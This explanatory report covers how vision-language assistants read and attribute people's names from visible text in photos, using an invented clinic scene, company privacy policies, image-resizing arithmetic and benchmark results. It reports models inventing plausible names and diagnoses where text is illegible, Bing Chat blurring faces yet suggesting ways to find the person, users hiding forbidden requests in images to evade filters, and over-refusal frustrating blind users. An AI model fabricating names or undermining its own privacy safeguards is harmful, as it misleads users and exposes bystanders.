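# Reading people's names from visible text in photos: badges, mail, ID cards and screens

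## From visible text to a named person

Vision-language models are AI systems that take images and text as input and answer in text. They power the image features of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar assistants, and people use them to translate menus, fill in forms and describe a room to someone who cannot see it. Photo queries have become common. In *Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs*, Zaree, Katevas and colleagues (2026) cite Google's figure of more than 20 billion visual searches a month through its Lens tool. Photos of ordinary places often contain names, on badges, post, pill bottles, identity cards and screens, so an assistant that can read text can often name someone without examining their face. Companies wrote their first rules on naming people with faces in mind, and it is not obvious how far those rules apply to a name on a badge.

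The example throughout is an invented photo that a visitor takes on a phone in a clinic waiting room. A nurse in blue scrubs stands on the left, and the card on her lanyard reads "Priya N., RN" (registered nurse). An envelope on a low table is addressed to R. Tanner, 8 Quay Street. A man sits nearby with a prescription bottle on the chair beside him, and the pharmacy label gives a patient's name, W. Bell, a drug and a dose. A monitor behind the reception desk shows a video call, with "Lena" under one face and "Dr M. Abbott" under the other.

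All of these people are bystanders, meaning that their image or data is in the photo but they are not the user. That includes R. Tanner, who may be at home on Quay Street and may never have been to the clinic.

### Transcription, attribution and lookup

Suppose the visitor sends the photo to an assistant and asks who the nurse is. The assistant could answer, "The badge on her lanyard reads 'Priya N., RN'." This is *transcription*, which means reporting only the words in the picture. Software has done a narrow form of this for decades with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns writing in an image into machine-readable text.

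Or the assistant could answer, "She is Priya N., a registered nurse." That is *attribution*, which means stating that a name in the picture belongs to a particular person in it. The difference between reading a name and attributing it seems minor for a badge on its wearer's chest, but it matters more for the bottle. "The label reads W. Bell" is true if the assistant read the label correctly, but "The man in the chair is W. Bell" could still be false. He may have collected the bottle for his wife, or an earlier patient may have left it behind. If the statement about the man is true, it tells the visitor what medicine a stranger takes.

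A third possible answer is "The clinic's website lists one nurse with that first name and initial. Her full name is on the staff page, and she also appears in the results of a local running club." This is *lookup*, which uses a name and other details from the picture to find more information about the person. A visitor could have read the badge from across the room, but could not have learned the nurse's surname or running times from it. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, is concerned with an extreme case of lookup, in which a chatbot gives out someone's home address. When its writer asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for one, all of them refused, at least at first.

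An assistant could give all three answers without *facial recognition*, which means working out who someone is from the features of their face. It could still give them if every face in the clinic photo were blurred.

In *MultiPriv*, a study of privacy risk, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) draw a similar line between "perception", where a model extracts private details from an image, and "reasoning", where it connects those details to one individual. For names, these roughly correspond to transcription and attribution. To test the reasoning step, they created 40 synthetic people, each with ten images and a written description, and tested more than 50 models on linking the details. This is harder than matching a badge to the person wearing it, because the clues are spread across different images and documents.

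They also express the distinction as a formula. If the model extracts details from an image *x* but does not identify the person they belong to, the risk is a small value, ε. If it does identify the person, the risk is λ, which is far larger and represents how serious the exposure is.

Transcribing text can be harmful even without attributing it to anyone, at least when the text carries enough detail by itself. A name already points to a person, and Sun and colleagues list names among the "direct identifiers", along with faces and ID numbers. A reader could use "R. Tanner, 8 Quay Street" to find someone's home without seeing a face or relying on any reasoning by the model. Transcription seems harmless for a label that shows a drug and a dose but has the name torn off.

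### Why assistants began refusing to name people

The refusals go back to 2023, and blind users were among the first to encounter them. In March of that year, OpenAI announced GPT-4 as a model that could respond to images as well as text, though most people could use it only with text. OpenAI gave early access to Be My Eyes, whose app connects blind people to sighted volunteers, and the two companies built Be My AI, which describes a user's photos. One tester, Jonathan Mosen, used it to work out which dispenser in a hotel bathroom held the shampoo. In July, the New York Times reported, in an article republished by Deccan Herald, that the app had stopped describing people's faces to Mosen. He instead got a message that the faces had been obscured for privacy reasons.

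Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the newspaper that the model could recognise mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It could identify Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, but not his staff. The article gives several reasons for holding the feature back. Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric information, including faceprints. The model might comment on someone's gender or emotional state. Agarwal said it could also hallucinate a name for someone "on the threshold of being famous", or call one technology executive by another's name.

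Other companies were just as wary. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, Google's chatbot Bard refused to discuss images of people and deleted the images. Microsoft's Bing Chat blurred the face but then suggested ways to find the person through Google Images, social media or the image search engine TinEye, which undermined the blurring if its aim was to keep strangers anonymous.

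OpenAI released image input to paying ChatGPT users that autumn. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), its report on the model's safety testing, lists "Identity" among the requests the model refuses. In these requests, a user uploads an image of a person and asks who they are, or uploads two images and asks whether they show the same person. OpenAI tested whether the model would name people from their faces, using photos of celebrities, politicians and, to stand in for private individuals, its own employees. It reported that the model refused more than 98% of the time.

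The card has no rule for a name written in the picture, though it mentions writing in other contexts. OpenAI ran an OCR tool over uploaded images to catch forbidden requests that users had typed into a picture to get round the text filters. Testers at Be My Eyes noticed that the model had become better at reading. Be My Eyes also warned its users not to rely on the tool for prescriptions, out of concern that it might misread a label, not for the patient's privacy.

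OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), has the same gap. The company explained that it had limited ChatGPT's ability to make "direct statements about people" because ChatGPT is not always accurate and because people deserve privacy. It also described the model as proficient at transcribing English text, but did not discuss text that could identify someone, such as a name on a lanyard.

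Of the reasons from 2023, the worry about invented names mostly does not apply to the lanyard. The system card calls the underlying problem "ungrounded inference", meaning a conclusion that nothing in the image or text justifies. One of its examples is the question "what job does she have?" about a picture of a person. Usually a model could only guess the answer, whereas in the clinic photo it is printed on the nurse's badge. An assistant could still misread the badge, but it would not be making up a name from the look of someone's face.

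Biometric privacy is also less of a concern when a name comes from visible text. The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10*, the definitions section of the state's biometric privacy law, covers a "scan of hand or face geometry" and expressly excludes photographs, writing samples and written signatures. Reading a badge doesn't involve such a scan. But Europe's General Data Protection Regulation protects *personal data*, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, and that includes a name on an envelope even when no face is involved.

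The privacy concern applies just as much when the name comes from visible text. If Priya N. would rather a stranger not know her name, she is unlikely to care whether the assistant got it from her face or her badge.

Later rules did not settle the matter, because their wording shifted between recognising faces and giving names. In 2024 Anthropic instructed Claude to respond as if it were "completely face blind" (quoted in Willison 2024). The instruction's reasoning is about faces, but it forbids naming any human in an image that contains a face. Read literally, it also rules out "She is Priya N." An August 2025 version of Anthropic's developer guide to image input describes the limit more broadly still, as a refusal to "identify (i.e., name) people in images". *MMPB* (2025), a paper on personalising vision-language models, describes leading models in general as trained to avoid both facial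 identification and "associating a name with a face", which includes matching the name on a badge to its wearer.

### Two questions

That leaves the question of whether transcription counts as identifying someone. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, come close to saying it does. They count a "disclosure risk" whenever a model outputs sensitive information directly from its input. In their tests, the input is a picture of a form with fake details. The user plays a role, such as a hiring manager with a job application or a bank employee with a loan form, and asks for the applicant's email address, phone number or social security number. They count it as a leak if the model reads out the requested information.

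The obvious objection is that the hiring manager already has the form, so the model has told him nothing he could not have read himself. Reading forms is also a large part of why offices want these tools. Chen and colleagues defend their choice in an appendix, arguing that the model is still processing personal data. Both sides may be right, since an act can fall under data protection law without being a leak in the everyday sense. Sun and colleagues, who assign a tiny ε to unlinked details, would presumably worry much less about the form than about what the model connects it to.

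The other, more practical question is when an assistant should withhold a name it can read. For Zaree and colleagues, who use a name badge as their example, the answer depends on what the user asked. An assistant needs the badge's text if the user asks it to read the badge, but not if the user asks about the wearer's clothes. If a visitor asks what colour the nurse's scrubs are, the assistant has no reason to mention Priya's name.

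They also measured how much private text a photo exposes beyond what the question requires. On a set of 186 image-and-question pairs drawn from 65 images, sending the whole picture to an online model made 80.2% of the private text recoverable in cases where the question did not call for it. This figure measures what the recipient could extract and does not show that assistants reveal names unprompted.

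Need alone is not enough to justify disclosure, though. Zaree and colleagues assume that whatever the question requires is eligible for disclosure, and they don't address whether the user is entitled to it. The visitor who asks outright for the name on the pill bottle "needs" the label in their sense, but it is far from clear that he should get it.

Refusing can also harm users. *Over-refusal* means declining a request that the assistant's own rules permit or that does no harm, and it most affects people who cannot read the badge themselves. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes described its users' frustration at losing what "a sighted person obtains from just looking around". The company wanted descriptions of faces, and said it was not asking for facial identification. The complaint applies more strongly to a name badge, since clinics hand out badges so that patients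 can read them.

Deciding whether transcription counts as identification would not settle when to read a name out. Reading W. Bell's label to a stranger could be a bad idea even if transcription is not identification, and telling a blind patient that the badge in front of her reads "Priya N., RN" might be fine even if it is.

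## How a model reads small text in a photo

An assistant can read a name only if the letters are still legible in the copy of the photo that reaches the model, which is often much smaller than the one on the phone. In the clinic photo, the nurse's badge is large enough to stay legible under most companies' image size limits, but the address on R. Tanner's envelope may not be. When only part of a name is legible, the model may guess the rest without indicating that it has done so.

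### From pixels to words

The service first shrinks an uploaded photo if it is larger than the model accepts. Software then divides the picture into a grid of small squares called patches. Claude's patches measure 28 by 28 pixels, according to the current version of Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*. OpenAI's recent models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The model's vision encoder converts each patch into a list of numbers representing what is in it. In Claude, each patch takes up one *token*, the unit in which a model handles both words and images.

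The language model receives the image tokens together with the visitor's question and writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it calculates the probability of every possible next token, given the picture, the question and what it has already written. The model has no separate reading step and produces "Priya" the same way it produces any other word, so the result depends partly on the marks on the card and partly on what the model learned about language in training.

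In a dedicated OCR program, one component usually analyses the page layout, another then finds the text, and a third recognises the characters (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, *When Low CER is Not Enough*, 2026). These programs, such as the free engine Tesseract, also attach a confidence score to what they read. For the clinic photo, one might return "Priya" with 96% confidence and "Tanner" with 41% (invented figures), and a clerk could then check everything below 80% by eye.

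A vision-language model would normally give both names in the same fluent prose. It calculates probabilities as it writes, but chat assistants do not usually display them. Gardella and colleagues suggest using these probabilities to estimate uncertainty, though they leave open whether a low probability would identify the invented words.

### What resizing does to the letters

Suppose the visitor's phone saves the photo at 4032 by 3024 pixels. The letters on the badge are 40 pixels high, and those on the envelope, which is further away, are 12 pixels high.

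An older version of Anthropic's *Vision*, from the time of the Claude 3 models, gives a limit of about 1,600 tokens per image and estimates the number of tokens as width times height divided by 750. The largest 4:3 picture that fits is 1268 by 951 pixels. Reducing the photo's long side from 4032 pixels to 1268 shrinks each side to 31% of its length and removes about nine-tenths of the pixels. The badge letters shrink from 40 pixels high to about 13, which is still readable, but the envelope letters shrink from 12 pixels to about 4. At that size "Tanner" and "Turner" differ by a few grey dots, and "R. Tanner" would be about 20 pixels wide, narrower than a single patch.

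The current guide sets higher limits for Claude 4.7 and later, allowing up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 4,784 tokens per image. The number of tokens is now the number of patches needed to cover the picture, ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉, with each division rounded up. At full size the clinic photo would need 144 × 108 = 15,552 tokens, over three times the limit. Under the resizing rule in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, it shrinks to 2212 by 1659 pixels, which takes 79 × 60 = 4,740 tokens. One more pixel of width would add an 80th column of patches and bring the total to 4,800, over the limit. At 55% of the photo's original width and height, the badge letters are about 22 pixels high and the envelope letters about 7.

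Claude models outside this group have a limit of 1,568 tokens, so the calculation for them gives almost the same result as under the older guide.

OpenAI's limits have changed even more. For GPT-4o, the service first fits the photo into a square of 2048 by 2048 pixels and then reduces the shorter side to 768, which leaves an image of 1024 by 768. For GPT-6 Astra, the default setting keeps the original dimensions if the image needs no more than 30,000 patches. The clinic photo needs 11,970 patches (126 × 95), so it isn't shrunk.

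| Model | Photo after resizing | Scale | Badge letters | Envelope letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1024 × 768 | 25% | 10 px | 3 px |
| Claude 3 | 1268 × 951 | 31% | 13 px | 4 px |
| Current Claude, standard limit | 1269 × 952 | 31% | 13 px | 4 px |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2212 × 1659 | 55% | 22 px | 7 px |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 4032 × 3024 | 100% | 40 px | 12 px |

These limits apply to developers who send images directly to the models. If an app compresses the photo first, some detail is lost before the limits apply, and Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read. Even so, small background text has become easier for models to read simply because they now receive more of the picture's detail. A casual upload that probably wouldn't have exposed R. Tanner's address under GPT-4o's limits probably would under GPT-6 Astra's.

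### Cropping and zooming

If a model shrinks large photos, a user can preserve detail by cropping the photo before uploading it. Suppose the visitor crops the photo to an area of 1000 by 750 pixels around the envelope. The crop needs 36 × 27 = 972 tokens, which is within the limit for every current Claude model, so the letters stay 12 pixels high instead of shrinking to 4 or 7. If the visitor then doubles the size of the crop to 2000 by 1500 pixels, the letters become 24 pixels high and the image is still within the limit for the newer Claude models. Enlarging a picture spreads each letter over more patches, though it adds no detail, and OpenAI recommends it for small text. AWS's *Image understanding limitations*, which covers Amazon's Nova models, recommends cropping for the same reason.

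*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) used TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in everyday photos, and grouped the questions by how much of the picture the answer took up. GPT-4o's accuracy was 7 percentage points lower on small text than on medium text. Two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, were 11 and 12 points less accurate on small text than on large text, even though their developers had trained them on TextVQA's training questions. When a person cropped the photos around the relevant area, every model did significantly better on the small and medium text. Since the writing itself was the same, the models' trouble seems to have come largely from its size in the frame.

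A model with image tools can crop a photo itself. Given the shrunken clinic photo, it might notice a pale rectangle on the table and call a tool that cuts that area out of the original file and returns it as a new image. The tool needs access to the full-size file, because cropping the shrunken copy would only produce a larger blur. Anthropic's tools for operating a computer can similarly send the model "zoom images" of a screen as well as full screenshots.

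Zooming can therefore reveal names that nobody meant to photograph. A phone screen about 1,200 pixels wide shows the clinic photo at roughly 30% of its full size, which makes the writing on the envelope less than 4 pixels high. The visitor could zoom in on it, but he would need a reason to look there, and he may not know that he has photographed anyone's address. A model asked to describe the photo in detail might zoom in on the envelope as a routine step.

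Anthropic advises against cropping out important context just to enlarge the text, and warns that Claude may make mistakes or hallucinate with images under 200 pixels. A narrow strip containing only the words on the badge could easily be that small. It would also leave out the nurse, removing the evidence that the badge is hers.

### How well models read

Older reading tests have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. On DocVQA, which asks questions about scanned documents, the open model Qwen2.5-VL scored 96.4%, close to the human score of 98.1%. *OCRBench v2* (Fu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) cites that result as a reason for building a harder benchmark. The new benchmark has 10,000 hand-checked questions covering 23 tasks and 31 kinds of scene or document. A private set of 1,500 images is kept for testing models on pictures that could not have been in their training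 data.

Most of the models tested scored below 50 out of 100 overall, but scores varied widely between skills. On the English questions, GPT-4o scored 61.2 for recognising text and 77.5 for extracting information such as the fields of a form. It scored only 26.7 on questions that depended on where a piece of text was, and zero when it had to give both the words and their exact position. Google's Gemini Pro did best on that task, with 13.5. These models could often read a word but not locate it precisely, which is a weakness if the next step is to match a name to a person. They date from 2024 and early 2025, though, and newer models may well do better.

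Later benchmarks focus on harder material, and their results vary widely. The usual measure is the *character error rate*, which is the number of characters a model gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number in the correct text. *METATR* (2026), a benchmark of documents in many languages, reports error rates of 17.6% on printed pages and 28.5% on handwritten ones for Gemini 3 Pro, and 58.9% and 59.5% for GPT-5.1. The small open model DeepSeek-OCR reached 234.5% on handwriting. A rate can exceed 100% when a model keeps inventing words, because each added character counts as an error.

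The most detailed recent results on handwriting come from *WildHandBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 500 handwritten documents, including 62 from medical settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 71.85%, while people who saw the same images without outside help scored 77.09%. The top model on a comparable benchmark of mostly printed documents scores 96.34%.

The human lead came from tables and formulas. On ordinary handwritten text, Gemini's transcriptions were closer to the correct version than the human ones, with an edit distance of 24.3% against 30.1%. Zhang and colleagues think this is partly because the models followed the required format more closely. Claude Opus 4.8 was much further off, at 53.3%. Two-thirds of the documents were in simplified Chinese and all the human readers were native Chinese speakers, so the comparison may not hold for an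 English prescription.

Gardella and colleagues compared vision-language models with dedicated OCR programs on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, most of them typewritten and scanned from poor microfilm. The best vision-language model, Qwen 3.6, had a median error rate of 1.7% per page, compared with 5.7% for the best traditional program, DocTR. Averaged over all the pages, however, Qwen's error rate was slightly higher, at 11.2% compared with DocTR's 10.2%, because Qwen occasionally failed badly, for example by skipping large parts of a page or repeating itself.

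These results don't include an error rate for names on badges and envelopes in casual photos. A printed badge in good light is much easier to read than a microfilmed police report, so an assistant will probably read "Priya N., RN" correctly. The results for handwriting and damaged pages are a better guide to how well it would read an envelope or a label that has partly peeled off a bottle.

### Why names go wrong differently

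An overall error rate counts all characters equally, so it is a poor measure of how reliably a model reads names. If a model copies a 2,000-character page perfectly except that it turns "Tanner" into "Turner", its two errors give an error rate of only 0.1%, but the page now refers to someone else. For this reason, Gardella and colleagues recommend that benchmarks score names, dates and other key facts separately.

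Names are also harder to guess correctly. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates partly hidden text using the word "Beautiful" with the letters "ti" covered. A reader can fill the gap in "Beau__ful" confidently because only one common English word fits. But "T__ner" on an envelope could be Tanner or Turner. A model can infer from the surrounding words that this is a surname but not which one, so it favours the fitting surname it saw most often in training.

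One way to test how far a model relies on such habits is to give it nonsense text. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) explains that a model that reads the image should copy the letters on the page, while one that relies on its knowledge of the language will change them into real words. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) applied this kind of test to DeepSeek-OCR. The model turned "ayreadl" into "already", the word the researchers had scrambled, but it turned "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", into "expected". Like these scrambled words, an unfamiliar surname has a spelling the model treats as unlikely, so people with rare names are presumably at greater risk of having them "corrected".

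*CHURRO* (2025), a study of historical documents, found that small errors often occur in proper names, such as "Suso" misread as "Süss". *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (2026) cites work on birth certificates by Bottaioli and colleagues, in which models that both transcribed and standardised middle names sometimes added one for a person who had none.

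The closest case to the clinic photo is a handwritten medical note in Zhang and colleagues' collection. The doctor signed it 拾红 (Shi Hong), and the surname Shi (拾) is rare in China. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the name as 杨鹏 (Yang Peng), and Yang is one of the country's most common surnames. It also replaced the first two of the three diagnoses with different, medically plausible ones. The human reader wrote question marks for the name and most of the diagnosis, which made the transcription less complete but would not have led anyone to contact the wrong doctor.

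Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how often errors come from expectations about language more than from the image. They called these errors "prior-driven". They used a separate language model to compare each wrong text with the correct text, and counted an error as prior-driven if the wrong text was more predictable or if the error was added text with no counterpart on the page. By this measure, 49% of human errors were prior-driven, compared with 63% to 91% of the models' errors.

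The gap almost disappears for ordinary text, however, where the figure was 67% for people, 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 65% for Kimi K3, a Chinese open model. Most of the overall difference comes from tables and formulas, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the measure exaggerates the problem for formulas. People evidently tend to read bad handwriting as likely words too. The doctor's signature suggests that the more important difference is whether the reader admits they can't read something, which the measure does not capture directly.

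Telling a model to admit when it can't read something may not be enough to stop it from inventing text. When Gardella and colleagues could write their own prompt, they told the models not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable passages as "[ilegible]". Most of the vision-language models they compared still produced plausible words for a part of a page that contained no readable text. Poor image quality was not always the cause, since some models added names to lists or replaced one person's name with another's even when the original was easy to read.

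Models seem to get better at leaving out characters they can't read when they are trained to do so. He and colleagues built a test of 400 examples from identity cards, receipts and similar documents, and blurred or covered some of the characters. A model had to copy the clear characters and any obscured ones that a person could still make out, and leave a space for the rest. GPT-4o scored 30.2%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.0%. These scores probably understate how well the models could read, because GPT-4o scored lower on the clear characters than on the unclear ones, which suggests that the models also struggled to sort the characters as the test required. He and colleagues then trained a small version of Qwen2.5-VL with rewards for following those rules, and it reached 58.1%. Its scores on ordinary reading tests stayed about the same, so a model can learn to leave gaps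 without becoming much worse at reading.

Someone using an assistant today can compare answers from different assistants, though they have no confidence score to check. Gardella and colleagues found that different models invented different words for the same unreadable patch of a page. If one assistant reads the name on an envelope as "R. Tanner" and another reads "R. Turner", at least one of them is wrong, and it makes sense to check a closer crop before relying on either. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both models could have guessed the more common surname.

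## How a name gets attached to a person in the picture

An assistant that has read a name correctly still has to infer whose it is from the position of the writing, the kind of object it is on and the object's layout. In the clinic photo, these clues are strong for the nurse, who has her badge on her chest. They are weak for the man in the chair, because the bottle beside him reads "W. Bell" and the envelope on the table is addressed to R. Tanner. At most one of these names is his, and both may belong to other people.

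### Television captions and race bibs

Long before chat assistants existed, engineers had to write explicit rules for attaching names to people in pictures. REPERE, a French evaluation campaign of the early 2010s, tested how well systems could identify who was speaking and who was visible in television programmes. One source of names was the on-screen caption. Damnati, Favre and colleagues point out in *Person name recognition and linking from overlay text in TV broadcast shows* (2014) that broadcasters often use captions to introduce a guest or journalist appearing for the first time. A system could therefore guess that a name belonged to whoever was speaking when it appeared.

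Gay, Dupuy and colleagues (2014) describe two difficulties with captions. Captions are rare, so a system has to group all the appearances of one person and copy the name to each of them. And when several names and several people appear together, it isn't clear which name belongs to whom. Copying makes a wrong match worse, because it can mislabel someone for the rest of the programme.

In *Fusion of Speech, Faces and Text for Person Identification in TV Broadcast*, Bredin et al. found that on-screen names could greatly improve the identification of both speakers and faces in the REPERE campaign's 2012 trial run. Their workshop presentation gives REPERE's error measure, which adds up the wrong names, missed people and false alarms, then divides the sum by the number of people to be named. A wrong name therefore counted no more heavily than a blank. That may be fine for searching a television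 archive, but when reading a name on a pill bottle, it is much better to leave a blank than to give the wrong name.

*Weakly Supervised Training of Speaker Identification Models* (2018) reports results for a later system on REPERE's broadcasts. Measured by time, the system gave the right name for 80% of the speech it labelled (precision) and 68% of the speech it should have covered (recall). This was a good result for the field, despite the error rate.

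*Racing Bib Numbers Recognition*, by Ben-Ami, Basha and Avidan, describes a system that used position to link bib numbers to runners in race photos. It found a runner's face, estimated where the bib should be and read the number there. The organiser's entry list can then turn the number into a name. *Running Event Visualization using Videos from Multiple Cameras* (2019) found that recognising runners by their appearance worked better than reading text alone. However, the appearance model learned from images that the text reader had selected, and wrong selections made the model less accurate.

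Captions and bibs are easy cases because, like name badges, they are meant to show viewers who is who. An address is for delivering a letter, and a pharmacy label is for instructing the patient what to take, so neither is meant to identify a person in a room.

### What each kind of object shows

A worn badge is usually good evidence of the wearer's name, but it is not proof. *An Evaluation of General-Purpose Optical Character Recognizers* describes a similar problem in races, where timing systems register the tag a runner carries but don't check who is carrying it. This has led to incorrect results and problems with insurance. A nurse who forgot her badge might borrow a colleague's, and a visitor's pass may show the host's name as well as the visitor's.

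Names on clothing are much less reliable. Plenty of people wear a football shirt with Messi's name on the back or a jumper with Tommy Hilfiger's on the front. A model that treated every name on a person's chest or back as the wearer's would get nearly all of them wrong. It has to recognise what kind of object the name is on before the position of the name is much use.

A genuine identity card links the printed name to the face in its portrait, but it doesn't show who is holding the card. A barman checking a customer's age holds the customer's card, and a hotel receptionist may be holding a whole family's passports. To link the portrait to someone in the room, an assistant would have to compare two faces, which is facial recognition. Without that comparison, it can name the person in the portrait but can only guess who is holding the card.

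An envelope often carries two names, the addressee's and the sender's. The addressee's is usually in the middle of the front, while the sender's is smaller and may be in a corner or on the back. A model that confuses the two will mistake the sender for the addressee. Even a correct reading shows only that someone addressed a letter to R. Tanner at 8 Quay Street. Tanner may have moved out years ago. In a photo taken at a clinic, a patient might have brought the letter to show the receptionist, or a neighbour might have picked it up to post. If the user has photographed a letter he is about to send, the sender's name is his own and the addressee is probably somewhere else.

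A prescription label can carry the names of the patient, the prescriber and the pharmacy, whose name may include its founder's surname. Only the patient's name is likely to belong to someone near the bottle, and even that link is uncertain. On a vet's label, the patient's name may be an animal's.

When a document contains many names, as a staff rota or court filing does, a model also has to work out each person's role. A filing may name a claimant, a defendant, several witnesses, a judge and some lawyers, and often only a heading or a column shows which is which. A model that mistakes a witness for the defendant could describe someone who reported an offence as the person accused of it. A woman photographed holding the filing could be any of these people, or a clerk who isn't named in it.

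Whom a name on a screen refers to depends on the program. The name in the corner of a website usually belongs to the account holder, who may have walked away without logging out. In a messaging app, the name at the top of a conversation is usually the other person's, and the phone owner's name may not appear. If a photo shows a man holding a phone with "Carol" at the top of the chat, Carol is probably the person he is writing to. In a group chat, a name above a message usually identifies its author.

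Video calls are more like television, because the software puts a name under each face. The names "Lena" and "Dr M. Abbott" on the clinic's monitor are therefore probably correct, though both people may be elsewhere. The label comes from the account or from whatever the participant typed. A child who joins on her mother's account appears under her mother's name, and six people sharing one camera also share one label.

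All of these objects can also appear in a photo without their owners, and models sometimes mention a person anyway. Madinei, Wen and Eckstein (2026), in *NOBODY Was There*, tested this with 664 pictures without people. Captions by 22 open models mentioned a person 48.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for human volunteers. The instructions invited speculation by asking for a "best guess of what might be happening", but the volunteers had the same instructions. The models mentioned people far more often when a picture contained things that people use, such as tableware, tools or devices, than when it contained animals or plants. The volunteers showed no such pattern.

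The models tended to describe a group of objects as something a person was doing, and mostly did not describe an imaginary figure. Telling Qwen3.5-9B not to mention people unless they were visible reduced its rate from 64.8% to 45.2%. Madinei and colleagues did not test names, but if a model infers from a bottle on a chair that somebody nearby is taking medicine, it could give that person the name on the label.

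### A worked example

Suppose a photo shows a person in the hallway of a shared house, with a letter on a side table. Three people live there and the letter is for one of them. The assistant doesn't know what any of them looks like, so it treats each as equally likely to be the addressee. The person in the photo could be a visitor, and the assistant puts the chance that they live in the house at 0.6. The chance that the letter names the person in the photo is then:

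P(addressee) = P(resident) × P(addressee, if a resident) = 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2

If the assistant attaches the name to the person anyway, it will be wrong 80% of the time. The person will be a visitor 40% of the time and one of the two other residents another 40% of the time (0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4).

The calculation assumes that the assistant has read the name correctly, that the letter is for a current resident and that being in the photo is unrelated to being the addressee. The last assumption fails if the person is opening the letter. That might raise the chance that they live there to 0.95 and the chance that a resident opening it is the addressee to 0.9, which gives a 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 chance that the name is theirs. A person's actions with an object can be much stronger evidence that the name on it is theirs than how close they are to it.

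The steps are different for a worn badge. Suppose that 98% of badge wearers have their own badge on, and that a model matches a badge to the correct wearer 97% of the time. If the model has also read the name correctly, the attribution is right with probability 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.95. These figures are also invented, and the matching rate depends heavily on the scene. It might drop to 70% if two nurses stand shoulder to shoulder with overlapping lanyards, which would lower the probability of a correct attribution to about 0.69.

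### Right text, wrong person

Matching a badge to its wearer is an example of what psychologists and neuroscientists call *binding*, working out which features belong to which object. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) points out that people do this so easily that they rarely notice there is a problem to solve. Vision-language models are noticeably worse at it, especially when a scene is cluttered or its objects share features.

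Early experiments by Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), reported in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, show why shared features matter. The researchers asked GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether a picture contained a particular shape. When the target was a green circle among red circles, the models were always right, however many red circles there were. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often as the number grew. The second task is harder because the picture contains green objects and Ls even when it contains no green L.

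Campbell and colleagues also had the models describe scenes of coloured shapes. The models made the most errors in scenes with the most chances to combine features wrongly. A model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, for example, might report a yellow X. People make similar mistakes when they have to judge a scene at a glance. In a hospital corridor, the staff may share almost every feature a model could use to tell them apart, including the colour of their scrubs and the design of their badges.

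In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that vision-language models keep track of objects by position, using each position as a kind of index for the object's features, and that binding errors occur when this indexing fails. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that when Qwen2.5-VL searched for a target, its attention went mainly to other objects that shared a feature with the target. Training models to write down the coordinates of one object at a time eliminated the binding errors in their tests. The tests used fairly simple tasks, such as counting and visual search, so the method may not work as well on a photo of a crowded ward.

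Newer benchmarks still find this problem. *CompoSET* (2026) tested 22 models that match pictures to captions, and compared changing an object's colour with swapping colours between objects. Most models did very badly on the swaps. DreamLIP was the exception, but it still scored only 18.6% on swapped colours, compared with 52.4% on changed ones. The gap was smaller for the leading commercial models. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested crowded scenes of similar objects, including questions about the colour of people's tops, and found that wrong answers often gave the colour of something else in the scene. Cropping the picture helped some models more than others.

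Shirt numbers in sport are closer to name badges. In *Native Association* (2026), Dmitriev and Liba, who work for a sports-video company, asked models to locate each player in 567 broadcast frames and read the player's number. Of the numbers it read correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to attach 24.2% to the right player. The figure was 21.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 5.7% for a much smaller model that Dmitriev and Liba had trained for the task.

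Gemini was better at naming people than these figures suggest. In 90% to 97% of its failures, it attached the number to no player, often because Gemini 3.1 Pro had drawn a box with no area. So it attached at most about 2.4% of the correctly read numbers (10% of 24.2%) to the wrong player. The smaller model failed by swapping numbers between overlapping players, so it may have attached more numbers to the wrong player than Gemini did. It also attempted harder cases, since it located 95% of the players, while the Gemini models located 70% and 77%. A model that read a person's name but attached it to no one would only have transcribed it, which does much less harm than naming the wrong person.

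Zooming in can make results worse. When Dmitriev and Liba reran their model on close-ups of players who appeared small or whom it was unsure about, it read more of the small numbers correctly, but its failure rate rose from 5.7% to 6.8%. A close-up of a crowded spot can include a neighbour's number, and the same could happen with badges.

General-purpose models also locate private details imprecisely. Sun and colleagues asked models to draw boxes around details such as faces, licence plates and bank card numbers, and scored how well each box overlapped the correct one, with 1 as a perfect match. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.52, GPT-5 0.41 and Claude Sonnet 4 0.22. The study's main scores for linking details to people are less informative here because wrong answers and refusals both count as failures, so a low score could come from a model that names the wrong people or one that declines to name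 anyone.

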